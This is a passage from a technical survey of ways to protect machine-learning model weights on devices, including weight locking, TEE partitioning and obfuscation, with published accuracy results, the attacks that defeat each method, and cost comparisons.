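Zhou and colleagues tested CustomDLCoder against software that searches packages, reads model files or converts them, and all of it failed. A simple keyword search, by contrast, still located every model that ModelObfuscator had disguised. But the tests of CustomDLCoder didn't include an attacker who watches the program run, which is an important omission because the program has to use the true weights just as the library did. Huang and colleagues also describe REDLC, which uses machine learning to analyse models that another tool, TVM, has compiled into programs. It works out the layers from the machine instructions and produces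 a model that a thief can train further. A developer might still choose CustomDLCoder for its speed and treat the extra secrecy as a bonus.

### AI tools that rebuild source code

The case for disguising the code depends on how much work it makes for a thief. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues argued that an attacker would have to reconstruct the modified library's source code from the finished program, which would take "significant manual effort". AI has since made this kind of work much easier. By 2026, hobbyists were using it to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years.

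Disguised models should be good targets for the same tools because an attacker can give the original app and the rebuilt version the same inputs and compare the answers. An AI agent can use these comparisons to keep correcting its work without a person checking each attempt. Neural networks are also more repetitive than games, since they reuse a small number of layer types. Deliberately scrambled code may be harder to rebuild than an ordinary game, and success with games doesn't prove that AI can defeat any particular disguise, but a developer can no longer assume that a thief needs weeks of expert labour.

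This changes how much a developer should spend on disguise. The company that sells a model for spotting faults in machine parts expected to lose $180,000 to theft over three years. If disguise stopped half of the thefts, it would be worth up to $90,000, or six months of an engineer's time at $15,000 a month. If AI tools meant that it stopped only a tenth of them, it would be worth up to $18,000, or about five weeks. File encryption takes much less work, so it could still be worth having at the lower figure, but the company would have little reason to develop an elaborate disguise.

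## Locking the weights so that a copy does not work without a key

Weight locking changes a model so that the version on the device gives good answers only with a key. A thief who copies everything except the key gets answers little better than guesses. File encryption, by contrast, protects a model only until the app decrypts it. The idea of weight locking comes from chip design, where engineers add key-controlled switches to a circuit so that a dishonest factory cannot sell working copies of it.

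*Turn Passive to Active* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviews 17 schemes that give good results only to authorised users. Researchers developed the best-known locks between 2019 and 2023 and tested them mostly on image classifiers that are small by current standards. The usual test was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training. Random guessing on it is right 10% of the time.

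### Scrambling every weight

The lock closest to ordinary encryption is Deep-Lock, which Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, apply to a model after training. A computer stores each weight as a string of bits. Deep-Lock derives a separate key for every weight from one master key, using the key schedule of AES, a standard encryption method. It then computes

locked weight = S(weight ⊕ key).

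The operation ⊕ flips each bit of the weight where the key has a 1. S is a fixed public table, called an S-box, that replaces each byte with another. If a byte of the weight is 00010010 and the key byte is 01000001, the first step gives 01010011, which the AES S-box replaces with 11101101. The device reverses both steps each time it runs the model.

The three test models were as accurate as before with the right key, but on average did no better than guessing when tested with 100 random wrong keys. The main drawback is that the locked model runs more slowly. Chen, Zheng and colleagues measured Deep-Lock on ResNet-18, a common image classifier, in *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* (2023). Classifying 1,000 images took 1.80 seconds instead of 0.76, and the model doubled in size.

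Alam and Mukhopadhyay point out that a thief cannot skip the check, as is possible with some software licences, because a wrong key produces wrong weights instead of an error message. They say that the unlocked model never stays in memory. But, as with an encrypted file, an attacker can collect the true weights from memory while the processor computes an answer.

### Changing how the neurons compute

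Other locks leave the weights readable and make the calculation depend on a secret. In HPNN, short for hardware-protected neural network, the secret is in the chip. HPNN attaches a key bit K to some of the neurons, the units that make up a layer, and computes each one's sum as

z = (−1)ᴷ (w·x + b),

where x is the input and w and b are the neuron's weights. If K is 0, the sum stays as it is, and if K is 1, its sign flips. The developer chooses the key before training, so the weights adapt to the flips. A chip without the key leaves out the flips, and the errors spread through the later layers.

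Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, report that accuracy dropped by 73.22 to 80.17% without the key. Flipping a sign takes almost no time, but the customer needs a chip that can flip signs, and the developer has to train the model from the start with the key in place.

The size of the key also matters. In 2024, Li, Zhao and colleagues tested HPNN in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*. A 128-bit key worked well on a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, which scored 98.1% with the right key and 7.5% with wrong ones. But even with a 196-bit key, ResNet-18 scored 95.2% with the right key and 94.9% with wrong ones, so a thief could have used the model without the right key.

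Passport layers need a secret input in addition to the user's. Many networks multiply a layer's results by a scale factor and add an offset. In *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, Fan, Ng and Chan (2019) calculate both numbers by running a secret set of values, the passport, through the layer's own weights. They designed passports mainly to prevent false ownership claims. Accuracy was unchanged with valid passports and fell sharply with forged ones. The extra calculation slows the network. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, ResNet-18 took 2.06 seconds to process 1,000 images with a later version of the method, compared with 0.76 seconds without protection.

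Chen and colleagues' own lock, EdgePro, requires less computation. It randomly picks 5% of the neurons in each layer as authorised neurons and gives each a fixed secret output, whatever the input. It also multiplies each layer's outputs by a secret factor. Training alternates between correctly labelled examples with the secret values in place and wrongly labelled examples without them, so the model learns to give wrong answers when the values are missing.

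ResNet-18 scored 87.10% on CIFAR-10 with the secret values, compared with 87.28% for an unprotected model, and 11.71% without them. Across the 12 image models tested, accuracy for authorised users fell by about 0.7 percentage points on average, but one model lost 3.25 points. The time to process 1,000 images rose by 18% on ResNet-18 and more than doubled on VGG-19, a larger network.

### Requiring a secret in the input

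A lock can also depend on the image the user submits. *Model Copyright Protection in Buyer-seller Environment* describes an input-sensitive network, which works only if the user first adds a faint secret pattern to each picture, a step that takes almost no time. The developer trains the network to classify pictures with the right pattern correctly and misclassify those with random patterns. In one test on CIFAR-10, a locked ResNet-18 scored 91.82% with the pattern and 5.16% on plain pictures, while an ordinary model scored 92.68%.

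A lock that cuts accuracy to 5.16% may be weaker than one that cuts it to 10%. Random guessing is right 10% of the time, so a model that scores lower must have some ability to recognise the correct class and avoid it. In one version of the lock, accuracy on plain pictures fell to 0.56%. A thief might recover many correct answers by choosing the class that the model rates least likely, but the paper did not test this attack.

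An older method scrambles small blocks of each picture with a key before passing the picture to the model. *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* (2020) reports that accuracy was close to normal with the key and far lower without it, and that the scrambling added no noticeable delay.

*ActiveGuard* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses a secret picture only to log in. Each user gets a slightly altered picture that the model assigns to a chosen class with an unusually low confidence, such as 0.30. An extra layer at the end of the model checks for that confidence. If it matches, the system reloads the model without the extra layer. Otherwise, the layer gives random answers. On CIFAR-10, authorised users got 91.46% accuracy and others got 10%. With ten classes and three confidence levels, the system could distinguish 30 users. The login does not slow later answers, but anyone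 who has the whole model can delete the extra layer and use the rest. ActiveGuard therefore suits a service on the owner's own server, but not a model on a phone.

### Altering a few influential weights

The last of these locks changes as little of the model as possible. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *NNSplitter*, start from a finished model with weights W and publish

L = W + S,

where S is zero almost everywhere. Mathematicians call such a set of numbers sparse. An ordinary processor multiplies the input x by the altered weights L, and a TEE removes the error:

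x·W = x·L − x·S.

Because S has few non-zero entries, the correction needs little computation. For VGG-11, another image classifier, changing 876 of 28.15 million weights reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.39% to 10.78%. The correction restored it to 92.39%.

The choice of weights matters, since changing the same number of randomly chosen weights lowered accuracy only to 91.42%. NNSplitter uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to find the parts of each layer where changes do the most damage. It keeps the new values within the model's normal range so that they do not stand out.

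It also alters only weights that are nearly equal to begin with, so the TEE can store one common value for all of them plus a list of their positions. At 4 bytes per number, the secret takes up

(876 + 1) × 4 = 3,508 bytes,

compared with about 113 MB for the whole model. This is a useful saving, since the researchers put the secure memory available to apps at about 10 MB.

The table compares the seven locks. The accuracies are for CIFAR-10, except that HPNN's are for handwritten digits and Deep-Lock's are for three image collections. The times for Deep-Lock, passports and EdgePro are for ResNet-18.

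| Lock | Accuracy with the key | Accuracy without it | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Lock | Same as the original | About the same as guessing | 2.4 times as long, double the size |
| HPNN, 128-bit key | 98.1% | 7.5% | Sign flips on a special chip |
| Passport layers | Same as the original | Much lower | 2.7 times as long (later version) |
| EdgePro | 87.10% | 11.71% | 1.2 times as long |
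| ActiveGuard | 91.46% | 10% | One check at login |
| Input-sensitive network | 91.82% | 5.16% | One addition per pixel value |
| NNSplitter | 92.39% | 10.78% | Corrections in a TEE |

### Retraining a locked copy

Low accuracy without the key shows only that a thief cannot use the copy as it is. A thief with some labelled examples can continue training the locked model until it works again. Most locks leave much of the original model for this training to build on. NNSplitter, for instance, leaves more than 99.99% of VGG-11's weights unchanged.

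To judge a lock against this attack, an owner should compare the retrained copy with a model trained from scratch on the same examples, which the thief could make without stealing anything:

gain from the theft = accuracy of the retrained copy − accuracy of a model trained on the thief's data alone.

Published tests seldom include the second number, but a rough comparison is possible for CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues retrained the locked VGG-11 on 10% of the training data, or 5,000 pictures. A good reference for a model trained on a small share alone is *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* by Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), who reached 79.74% accuracy with 4,000 labelled pictures.

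| Model | Labelled pictures used by the thief | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original VGG-11 | – | 92.39% |
| Locked with NNSplitter | 0 | 10.78% |
| Locked with NNSplitter, then retrained | 5,000 | 48.75% |
| Different network trained from scratch | 4,000 | 79.74% |

The gain from the theft is 48.75 − 79.74 = −30.99 percentage points, so taken literally, the thief would have done much better without the stolen model. The comparison is imperfect because Oliver and colleagues used a different network and tuned its settings on additional labelled pictures. Even so, the gap is too large to be good evidence for the lock. A thief can always discard the stolen weights and start again, so 48.75% can't be the best result possible with 5,000 pictures. The retraining was probably poor, and in 2026 tests attackers did recover weights that NNSplitter had protected.

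HPNN's result is more believable. Alam and Mukhopadhyay cite a test in which an attacker retrained a locked CIFAR-10 model on 10% of the data and reached 78.53% accuracy, 1.21 points below the same reference, so the attacker apparently gained little or nothing from the stolen weights. Li and colleagues also report that retraining HPNN from a wrong key takes more computing than training a new model. But a model with 78.53% accuracy is still quite useful, and a lock can't prevent attackers from reaching the accuracy that their own data allows.

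Deep-Lock's result should be interpreted with the same care. Its locked models were still no more accurate than guessing after retraining on 10% of the data. The S-box had turned the weights into effectively random numbers, which are a very poor starting point for training. A sensible thief would replace them with ordinary starting values and train a model as good as the thief's data allowed. The test therefore shows that the locked file contains almost nothing useful, which is also true of an encrypted file.

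Input-sensitive networks were tested against a stronger attacker, who retrained the model on all the plain training pictures. Accuracy stayed below 80% even after 1,000 passes through the data, but a thief with all those pictures could have trained an ordinary model to 92.68% accuracy. EdgePro's test was much easier for the defence, because Chen and colleagues allowed the attacker only 10% of the test pictures (1,000 for CIFAR-10) and ten passes through them.

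Even an owner's routine updates can break a lock. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, fine-tuned models locked with earlier methods, as an owner might do for a new customer or task. The models then reached accuracies of up to 87.01% without the key. An owner who fine-tunes a locked model should test it again without the key before releasing it. SCCH (2024), an Austrian software research centre that works on copy protection for industrial machines, also calls fine-tuning attacks on partly encrypted models a major threat.

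### Finding the key on the device

The other main weakness is that a legitimate user's device needs the key, or the unlocked values, to produce an answer. In EdgePro, Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker can read the device's memory at any time, but the device has to write the secret values into the authorised neurons whenever it runs. Such an attacker could read them there instead of searching for them. Searching can also work if there are very few secrets. In a small network with one authorised neuron, the researchers found a working substitute in as little as 16 seconds, but with two neurons it took them more than 13 hours.

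An attacker can find the secret pattern that unlocks an input-sensitive network by subtraction. The app adds the same pattern to every picture, so anyone who sees a picture before and after this step can calculate the pattern. Rounding at very dark or bright pixels may hide parts of it, but a few more pictures would fill the gaps. An attacker who has only the model can search for a pattern that makes it work. In the paper's tests, this search succeeded up to about 73% of the time against one version of the lock and below 20% of the time against the other, but the second version did not always withstand retraining.

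Putting the key in a tamper-resistant chip prevents a thief from reading it, but not necessarily from working it out. The attack on HPNN by Li and colleagues needs the locked weights and a licensed device that answers questions. It finds the key one neuron at a time:

1. The attacker uses the weights to calculate an input at which the neuron's sum is exactly zero. Below zero the neuron passes on nothing, and above zero it passes on the sum.
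2. The attacker changes the input very slightly, so that this neuron's sum would rise without a flip while the other sums in its layer stay the same.
3. If the device's output changes, the key bit is 0. If the output changes only when the attacker shifts the input the other way, the key bit is 1.
4. After finding all the key bits in a layer, the attacker moves on to the next.

For neurons that do not allow such a clean test, the attacker guesses the bits by training on the device's answers and then checks the guesses against the next layer. The attack recovered the whole key in all 12 test cases. The slowest case, a 196-bit key in a vision transformer (a larger type of image model), took 95,808 queries and just under two hours. The attack needs the model's scores for every class, so a device that reveals only the winning label would be harder to attack. A thief who has never had access to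 a licensed device or an online version of the model can't use this method.

Some locks on language models require the user to include a password in the prompt. *Locket* (2025), which studies how to sell access to individual features of a language model, argues against training passwords into the model because users can extract them from the weights and share them.

### Locks for larger and changing models

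AdaLoc, by Wang and colleagues, solves the update problem by using some of the model's own weights as the key. It selects a small set of influential weights, stores their positions and values, and sets them to zero in the distributed copy. In NNSplitter's notation, S is the negative of the removed weights. The owner changes only these weights in later updates, so customers need a new key but not a new model, and the rest of the model stays locked.

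On CIFAR-100, a similar test with 100 classes, accuracy without the key was 1.02%. With the key, the updated models did as well as models whose owners had fine-tuned every weight. Wang and colleagues rely on a TEE or similar hardware to store the key. They also suggest that reconstructing the missing weights of a multi-layer network could take a supercomputer millions of years. However, a thief doesn't need the exact weights and can retrain the model to find replacements that work about as well.

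Large language models are difficult to lock because they tolerate damage well. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that HPNN barely reduced the performance of four language models with about 4 to 8 billion weights in most settings. The paper's new lock, also called LLA, concentrates on a few neurons that produce unusually large values, because language models depend heavily on them.

LLA works in one part of the model, where a long list of intermediate values H meets a set of weights W. Before release, the owner mixes the weights with a rotation R and a secret reordering K. A chip with the key applies the same changes to H:

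(H R K)(Kᵀ Rᵀ W) = H W.

Kᵀ and Rᵀ undo K and R, so the result is unchanged. Without the key, the values reach the wrong weights and the model becomes unusable. The rotation spreads the effect of the large values over many neurons, so a thief can't restore most of the performance by finding the right positions for only a few. With a 7,168-bit key, the extra computation was less than 0.1%.

The attacks on LLA restored at most 86% of the protected neurons to their places when the lock covered 256 neurons, and at most 38% when it covered 8,192. Each attack had a time limit of two hours on one workstation, however, and a competitor could spend far longer. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a thief with enough computing power could train a replacement for the entire protected block. In the larger of their two models with the standard design, the part of the block that contains the lock has

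2 × 4,096 × 16,384 = 134,217,728 weights,

or less than 2% of the model's roughly 8 billion. The thief could keep the rest of the model and train the replacement to reproduce a licensed copy's answers.

Developers of image generators have started to use locks too. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) describes ModelLock, FMLock and PCDiff. The first two make a stolen generator produce poor pictures unless the user supplies the right key or condition. PCDiff was designed for diffusion models, which create pictures by gradually removing noise. The survey finds that such preventive methods are much less developed than methods for proving ownership.

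### When a lock is worth having

A lock is most useful against someone who gets the file but has never held the key, such as a criminal who copies a model from a backup or a cloud provider's storage and tries to sell it. The buyer would get a model that doesn't work and would need suitable data to repair it. File encryption gives the same protection, usually at a lower cost and without reducing accuracy. A lock has an advantage over encryption only if the device never has to assemble the true weights in ordinary memory. HPNN and LLA achieve this with special chips, and NNSplitter with a TEE.

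Such hardware also lets an owner distribute the model openly and sell access to it. Chakraborty and colleagues propose putting the locked model on a public sharing site, where anyone can download it but only customers with the right chip can use it. If the key is ordinary software, a dishonest customer can sell it along with the model. Giving each customer a different key may help the owner trace the leak. Eight of the 17 schemes in the survey by Xue, Zhang and colleagues can identify individual users.

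An owner can tie the model to characteristics of the customer's machine without using a special chip. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) describes "soft" locks, which make the model slower or less accurate on the wrong hardware, and "hard" locks, which check for a particular device or type of device. SCCH says its method needs no special hardware and works with models already running on production machines. These locks can discourage a customer from running one licence on several machines, but a skilled administrator may be able to imitate the expected machine or remove the check.

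The value of a lock also depends on how much data a thief has. For the company that sells a model for spotting faults in machine parts, rebuilding the model would cost $2 million, most of it for labelled photographs. A rival with only a few of these photographs would struggle to repair a locked copy, so a lock could be worthwhile if the customers' servers have a TEE to hold the key. The insurer's letter-sorting model is a poor candidate for a lock, because a rival needs only a few hundred labelled letters to adapt a public model and so has no reason to repair a stolen one.

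## Keeping part of the model in a protected area of the chip

NNSplitter stores a few kilobytes of corrections in a TEE and leaves the rest of the model outside. A partition goes further and runs part of the model inside the TEE, often whole layers, while a faster, ordinary processor runs the rest. The person holding the device can read only the outside part. Tests in 2023 showed that this part is very useful to anyone who also has the public base model, although designers of early partitions had expected it to be of little use to a thief.

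### Why developers split a model

Keeping the whole model in the TEE would be safer, but the TEEs in phones and desktop processors are slow and have little memory. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the 2023 study, puts the usable memory of Intel's SGX at about 93 MB, less than a quarter of what BERT base needs. These TEEs also cannot use the GPU, which is one reason for the slowdowns of up to 50 times.

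Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on a desktop computer. ResNet-18 classified 289 images a second on the GPU and fewer than 8 in the TEE, and VGG-16, a larger network, dropped from 103 to fewer than 2. The team treated 30 images a second as the minimum for a real-time service. Some data-centre GPUs, such as the Nvidia H100, have a protected mode, but an H100 cost about $30,000 in June 2024, while a fast consumer card without that mode cost less than $2,000.

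A simple formula shows how much a partition can save. Suppose the TEE is 30 times slower than the GPU, a ratio that Zhang and colleagues take from earlier work, and a share f of the computation runs inside it. Compared with running everything on the GPU,

running time = (1 − f) × 1 + f × 30 = 1 + 29f.

With 20% of the computation inside the protected area, the model takes 1 + 29 × 0.20 = 6.8 times as long. With 39% inside, it takes about 12 times as long. The formula leaves out the time to move intermediate values between the two processors, so real partitions are slower. A partition is therefore attractive only if the protected part is small.

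### Five ways to choose the hidden part

Engineers call the layers near the input shallow and those near the output deep. They also distinguish linear layers, which multiply their inputs by weights, from non-linear layers, which apply a fixed function to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Linear layers do nearly all the computation, and Zhang and colleagues put the non-linear share at about 1.5%.

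They reviewed 15 partition designs. Ten were relevant to a thief with access to the device, and they sorted those into five groups. The table shows the design they tested from each group.

| Hidden part | Design | Reason for the choice | Setting in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep layers | DarkneTZ | They reveal most about which examples the model was trained on | The last layer |
| Shallow layers | Serdab | Their results still resemble the user's input | The first four layers |
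| Large weights | Magnitude | Errors in a few large weights ruin the model | The largest 1% of weights |
| Random middle layers | SOTER | A secret multiplier can cheaply disguise the other layers | 20% of the layers |
| Non-linear layers | ShadowNet | They need little computation, and the linear layers are easier to disguise | All non-linear layers of the common ReLU type |

Not all of these designs were meant to prevent copying. Serdab was meant to hide a user's pictures from an untrusted server, and DarkneTZ mainly to keep training data private. But developers looking for an efficient way to protect a model might use any of them, and each leaves most of the weights, plain or disguised, where the device's owner can read them.

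### What a thief gained from the exposed part

Zhang and colleagues tested the five designs on three image classifiers: AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16. They trained each classifier, starting from public pre-trained weights, on four collections of pictures, which gave 12 cases for each design. The collections were CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which each have ten classes of objects; CIFAR-100; and UTKFace, which contains faces.

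The attack had three steps:

1. The attacker works out the protected model's architecture and downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent one.
2. The attacker copies the exposed weights into the matching places in the public model. For ShadowNet, the attacker first compares the disguised weights with the public ones to undo the disguise, which recovered 95% of them.
3. The attacker sends pictures to the protected model and uses the labels it returns to train the combined model.

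The query limit was 1% of the training set's size, or fewer than 500 pictures for CIFAR-10. The researchers found the black-box baseline by giving another attacker the same public model and queries but none of the protected weights. They divided each surrogate's accuracy by this baseline and averaged the ratios over the 12 cases. The third column of the next table shows the average of the accuracies themselves.

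| Protection | Surrogate's accuracy, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Average accuracy, 12 cases | Average ratio to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.91% | 84.2% | 4.28 |
| DarkneTZ | 87.55% | 78.3% | 3.92 |
| Serdab | 93.94% | 78.8% | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | 89.92% | 76.0% | 3.91 |
| SOTER | 92.61% | 73.1% | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet | 91.58% | 78.2% | 4.28 |
| Whole model in the TEE | 19.88% | 24.3% | 1.00 |

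With the five designs, the thief's surrogate was 3.76 to 4.28 times as accurate as the baseline, compared with 4.28 times when nothing was hidden. (The paper's introduction gives 4.24 for the unprotected model, and its individual results for ShadowNet average 3.98.) The partitions lowered the surrogate's accuracy by only about 5 to 11 percentage points.

The accuracies are better evidence than the ratios, which depend heavily on how many queries the attacker may send. With more queries, the baseline accuracy would be higher, so the same surrogate would have a lower ratio. The ratios also vary with the number of classes and how common each one is. On UTKFace the baseline was above 45%, so even a perfect copy could score only about twice as high.

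The designs did little better at protecting the training data. An attacker tried to tell whether particular pictures had been in the training set, where guessing is right half the time. The attack was 1.39 times as accurate as guessing against an unprotected model, and 1.16 to 1.39 times as accurate against the designs.

DarkneTZ and Magnitude had looked safer in their original tests because the thieves in those tests did not start from a public model. When Li and colleagues added two larger networks, ResNet-34 and VGG-19, the ratios for the five designs ranged from 3.85 to 4.56, compared with 4.57 without protection.

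### Why no fixed share was enough

Hiding more of the model protects it better but slows it down. Zhang and colleagues gradually increased the hidden part until theft was no more successful than the black-box baseline. They left out ShadowNet because the size of its hidden part can't be adjusted. In the other four designs, the TEE had to do an average of 82 to 95% of the computation. By the formula above, these models would take 25 to 29 times as long as on the GPU, so the owner would gain little speed over putting the whole model in the TEE.

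The averages obscure large differences between datasets. When AlexNet's deep layers were hidden, protecting 39.44% of the computation was enough for STL-10 and UTKFace, but CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 needed 100%. Magnitude's recommended setting worked quite well for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, where the surrogate reached 14.31% accuracy against a baseline of 12.07%. With the same design and network on CIFAR-100, the surrogate reached 74.68%.

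An owner therefore can't adopt a rule such as "hide the last third". To find a safe share, the owner has to attack the model at many settings and repeat this for every new model and dataset. If the safe share is 100%, the testing hasn't made the model run any faster.

### Why the exposed weights reveal so much

All five designs hide some layers only after fine-tuning has changed weights throughout the network. A thief can therefore read the fine-tuned weights of all the other layers and replace the hidden weights with public ones, which are often similar.

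DarkneTZ's setting in the test is an extreme example. It protects only the last layer, which in a ten-class ResNet-18 contains 5,130 of about 11 million weights. The thief has no public version of this layer for the owner's classes, but can train a new one from a few hundred labelled answers because the exposed layers already pick out the right features in a picture.

### Training the private part separately

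Zhang and colleagues' own design, TEESlice, reverses the order and separates the public and private parts before training. It has four steps:

1. The developer chooses a public model as the backbone and freezes it, so that private data never changes its weights. The main tests used ResNet-18.
2. The developer adds small private layers, called slices, that carry results from one backbone layer to another nearby. Each slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it leads to.
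3. Training on the private data adjusts the slices, together with a number for each slice that determines how strongly it affects the result.
4. The developer removes the slices with the smallest numbers and retrains the rest, repeating this as long as accuracy stays within 1% of an ordinary fine-tuned model's.

During inference, the TEE runs the slices and the backbone's non-linear layers, while the GPU runs the backbone's linear layers. The weights on the GPU are already public, so a thief learns nothing new by reading them.

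The values that pass between the two processors need protection too. If a slice had 500 inputs and an attacker could see everything entering and leaving it, about 500 suitable examples would give enough equations to calculate its weights. TEESlice therefore adds a random mask r to each value h before sending it to the GPU. A linear layer g has the property that

g(h + r) − g(r) = g(h),

so the TEE can subtract the mask's effect from the GPU's answer. Suppose the layer multiplies by 3, the value is 5 and the mask is 9. The GPU receives 14 and returns 42, and the TEE subtracts 3 × 9 = 27 to get 15, which is 3 × 5. The real system does this with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a masked value reveals nothing about the original.

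The GPU could also return false results to see how the slices react. To catch this, the TEE checks some results with a random test that takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication.

### How well TEESlice works and what it costs

With TEESlice, the surrogate averaged 29.1% accuracy, compared with 24.3% for the black-box baseline. The ratio of surrogate to baseline accuracy averaged 1.23 across 12 cases but ranged from 0.71 to 2.11, so protection was clearly weaker in one case, while in others the thief did better without the exposed backbone. With up to 30,000 queries on CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and a fully hidden model. Attempts to identify training pictures did no better than guessing. In a smaller test on BART, a language model, the surrogate averaged 55.49% accuracy, compared with 56.05% for the baseline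 and 81.46% without protection.

Accuracy for legitimate users fell by 0.34% on average. Some models improved, but ResNet-18 dropped from 79.94% to 76.79% on CIFAR-100, more than the 1% loss the pruning step was supposed to allow, so an owner should measure the loss on its own task. An earlier design, eNNclave, also used public layers outside the TEE but kept only the last layer private, and its accuracy fell by 34% on average. The slices at several depths appear to make a frozen backbone practical.

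On average, 4.95% of the computation had to run in the TEE, and the slices never needed more than 64 MB of its memory. The models processed between 41 and 86 images a second, on average 18 times as many as when they ran entirely in the TEE. However, TEESlice took 4.4 to 6.2 times as long as an unprotected ResNet-18 on the GPU. The formula predicts only 2.1 to 2.5 times for the same cases. Much of the difference comes from moving data between the processors, which took 36% of TEESlice's running time, while the GPU's work took less than 3%.

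Whether this slowdown matters depends on the device. A phone app that needs 30 images a second loses little if its speed drops from 289 to 58. The company that sells a model for spotting faults in machine parts is in a different position if its customers' servers are always busy. With servers that cost $200,000 a year, 4.4 times the running time would add

(4.4 − 1) × $200,000 = $680,000 a year,

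far more than the $120,000 that the protection was worth over three years.

To use TEESlice, the owner of a finished model has to train it again in the new form, which took about as long as the original training in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The system must also calculate the effect of every mask in advance, which takes as much computation as the layer itself. Like any protection that uses a TEE, TEESlice is only as secure as the TEE and does not prevent imitation.

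### Sending data in one direction only

*TBNet* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), designed for small devices such as the Raspberry Pi, avoids masks by never returning intermediate results to the ordinary processor. It turns a finished model into two parallel branches, one outside the TEE and one inside. At each layer, the outside branch sends its results to the TEE, which adds them to the inside branch's results. Only the inside branch produces the final answer, so an attacker cannot observe a hidden layer's output and train a replacement for it.

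The outside branch begins as a complete copy of the protected model, so the developer has to make it less useful. Training both branches together shifts some of the model's knowledge into the TEE. The developer then repeatedly removes 10% of the channels (groups of related values within the layers) from both branches and retrains them until accuracy falls by more than an agreed amount, then returns to the last acceptable version. Finally, the developer takes the outside branch back one further pruning step, so that its architecture no longer reveals the exact shape of the hidden branch.

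The owner thus gives up some accuracy for a smaller hidden model. Compared with running the original entirely in the TEE, TBNet used up to 2.45 times less protected memory and was up to 1.22 times as fast. TEESlice's speed-up was far larger, but it had a separate GPU, so the two results can't be compared fairly.

TBNet also has the weakness that Zhang and colleagues found in older partitions. Private data has shaped the weights in its outside branch, and a thief can fine-tune that branch. Li and colleagues similarly criticize MirrorNet, an earlier one-way design, because its exposed backbone leaks some private information. Before relying on TBNet, an owner should therefore attack its outside branch with a public model and realistic data.

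### Later attacks and language models

Other researchers have since found more ways to attack the older partitions. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes how a thief can locate the weights that Magnitude hides. A trained layer's weights form a smooth curve when sorted by size, but the substitutes for the hidden weights show up as clusters. A thief can also estimate SOTER's secret multiplier by comparing the multiplied weights with the public ones, because fine-tuned weights point in nearly the same direction as public ones.

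Language models make a good partition more valuable, because they are too large for most small TEEs, but they also make it harder to build. One advantage is that many developers already fine-tune them with LoRA, a method that leaves the public weights unchanged and trains two thin sets of weights beside them. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, LoRA in the setting that Li and colleagues used adds

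2 × 768 × 4 = 6,144 weights,

about 1% of the layer's 589,824. These additions can serve as TEESlice's private slices. An owner who has kept them separate from the public weights already has much of the necessary division.

The difficulty lies in attention, the step in which a language model compares the words of a text with one another. An ordinary layer multiplies the user's data by fixed weights, so the system can calculate a mask's effect in advance. Attention multiplies two values, q and k, that both depend on the user's text. With masks r and s, the GPU would compute

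(q + r)(k + s) = qk + qs + rk + rs.

The system can prepare only rs beforehand. The TEE would have to compute qs and rk while the user waits, and each takes as much computation as qk. Li and colleagues replace some attention steps with simpler ones that multiply only by fixed weights. The replacements are less accurate, so training determines where the model can tolerate them.

The researchers report that the slices needed only 0.089% of the computation on average, with an accuracy loss of 0.235%. They tested vision transformers, which have a similar structure to language models but classify pictures. The 0.089% excludes the other work in the TEE, and they gave no running times. The result is therefore weak evidence of how fast a chatbot protected this way would be.

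Storing the prepared corrections for the masks' effects is another obstacle. In the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the linear layers produce about 1.36 million values for each token. At 4 bytes each, the corrections take up about 5.4 MB per token, or 5.4 GB for a conversation of 1,000 tokens. The system can safely use each correction only once.

Designers are therefore tempted to store a small set of masks and mix them to make new ones. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) showed in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that this is unsafe, because all the mixtures share a pattern that an attacker can calculate from repeated observations. In one such system, they recovered the secrets of a layer in an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model in about six minutes. They also bypassed SOTER's checks for false GPU results, which rely on ten stored test inputs. A similar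 attack would probably work on TEESlice if its masks were made this way.

Saini and colleagues criticize simply splitting a model between the protected area and the GPU, because this protects the model incompletely and makes poor use of the GPU. Most recent designs for language models instead give the GPU disguised versions of the private weights. However, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports a successful attack on ArrowCloak, one of the newer disguises.

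Huang and colleagues describe TensorShield, which analyses a finished model to find its most critical sets of weights and hides only those. They report nearly the same protection as hiding the whole model, at up to 25 times the speed of earlier TEE methods. The analysis includes 23 to 85 minutes of measurements on the device. Because TensorShield splits the model after training, an owner should test it against a thief who has the public base model.

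Splitting a model may be less necessary on newer phones. Huang and colleagues also describe TZ-LLM, which runs a whole language model in the phone's TEE and gives the TEE protected access to the phone's AI chip. It lengthens the wait for the first token by 5.2 to 28.3% and slows the rest of the answer by only 1.3 to 4.9%.

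## Disguising the weights that an untrusted processor computes on

TEESlice keeps private weights off the GPU. Weight obfuscation instead lets the GPU compute on them, but the TEE disguises them first and corrects the GPU's results afterwards. The owner can usually apply the disguise to a finished model without retraining it, and the GPU still does most of the multiplication. By September 2026, however, researchers had defeated the best-known disguises for models fine-tuned from a public base model, producing surrogates almost as accurate as the originals.

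### How the TEE restores the result

A layer multiplies its input X by its weights W. Weight obfuscation replaces this one step with three:

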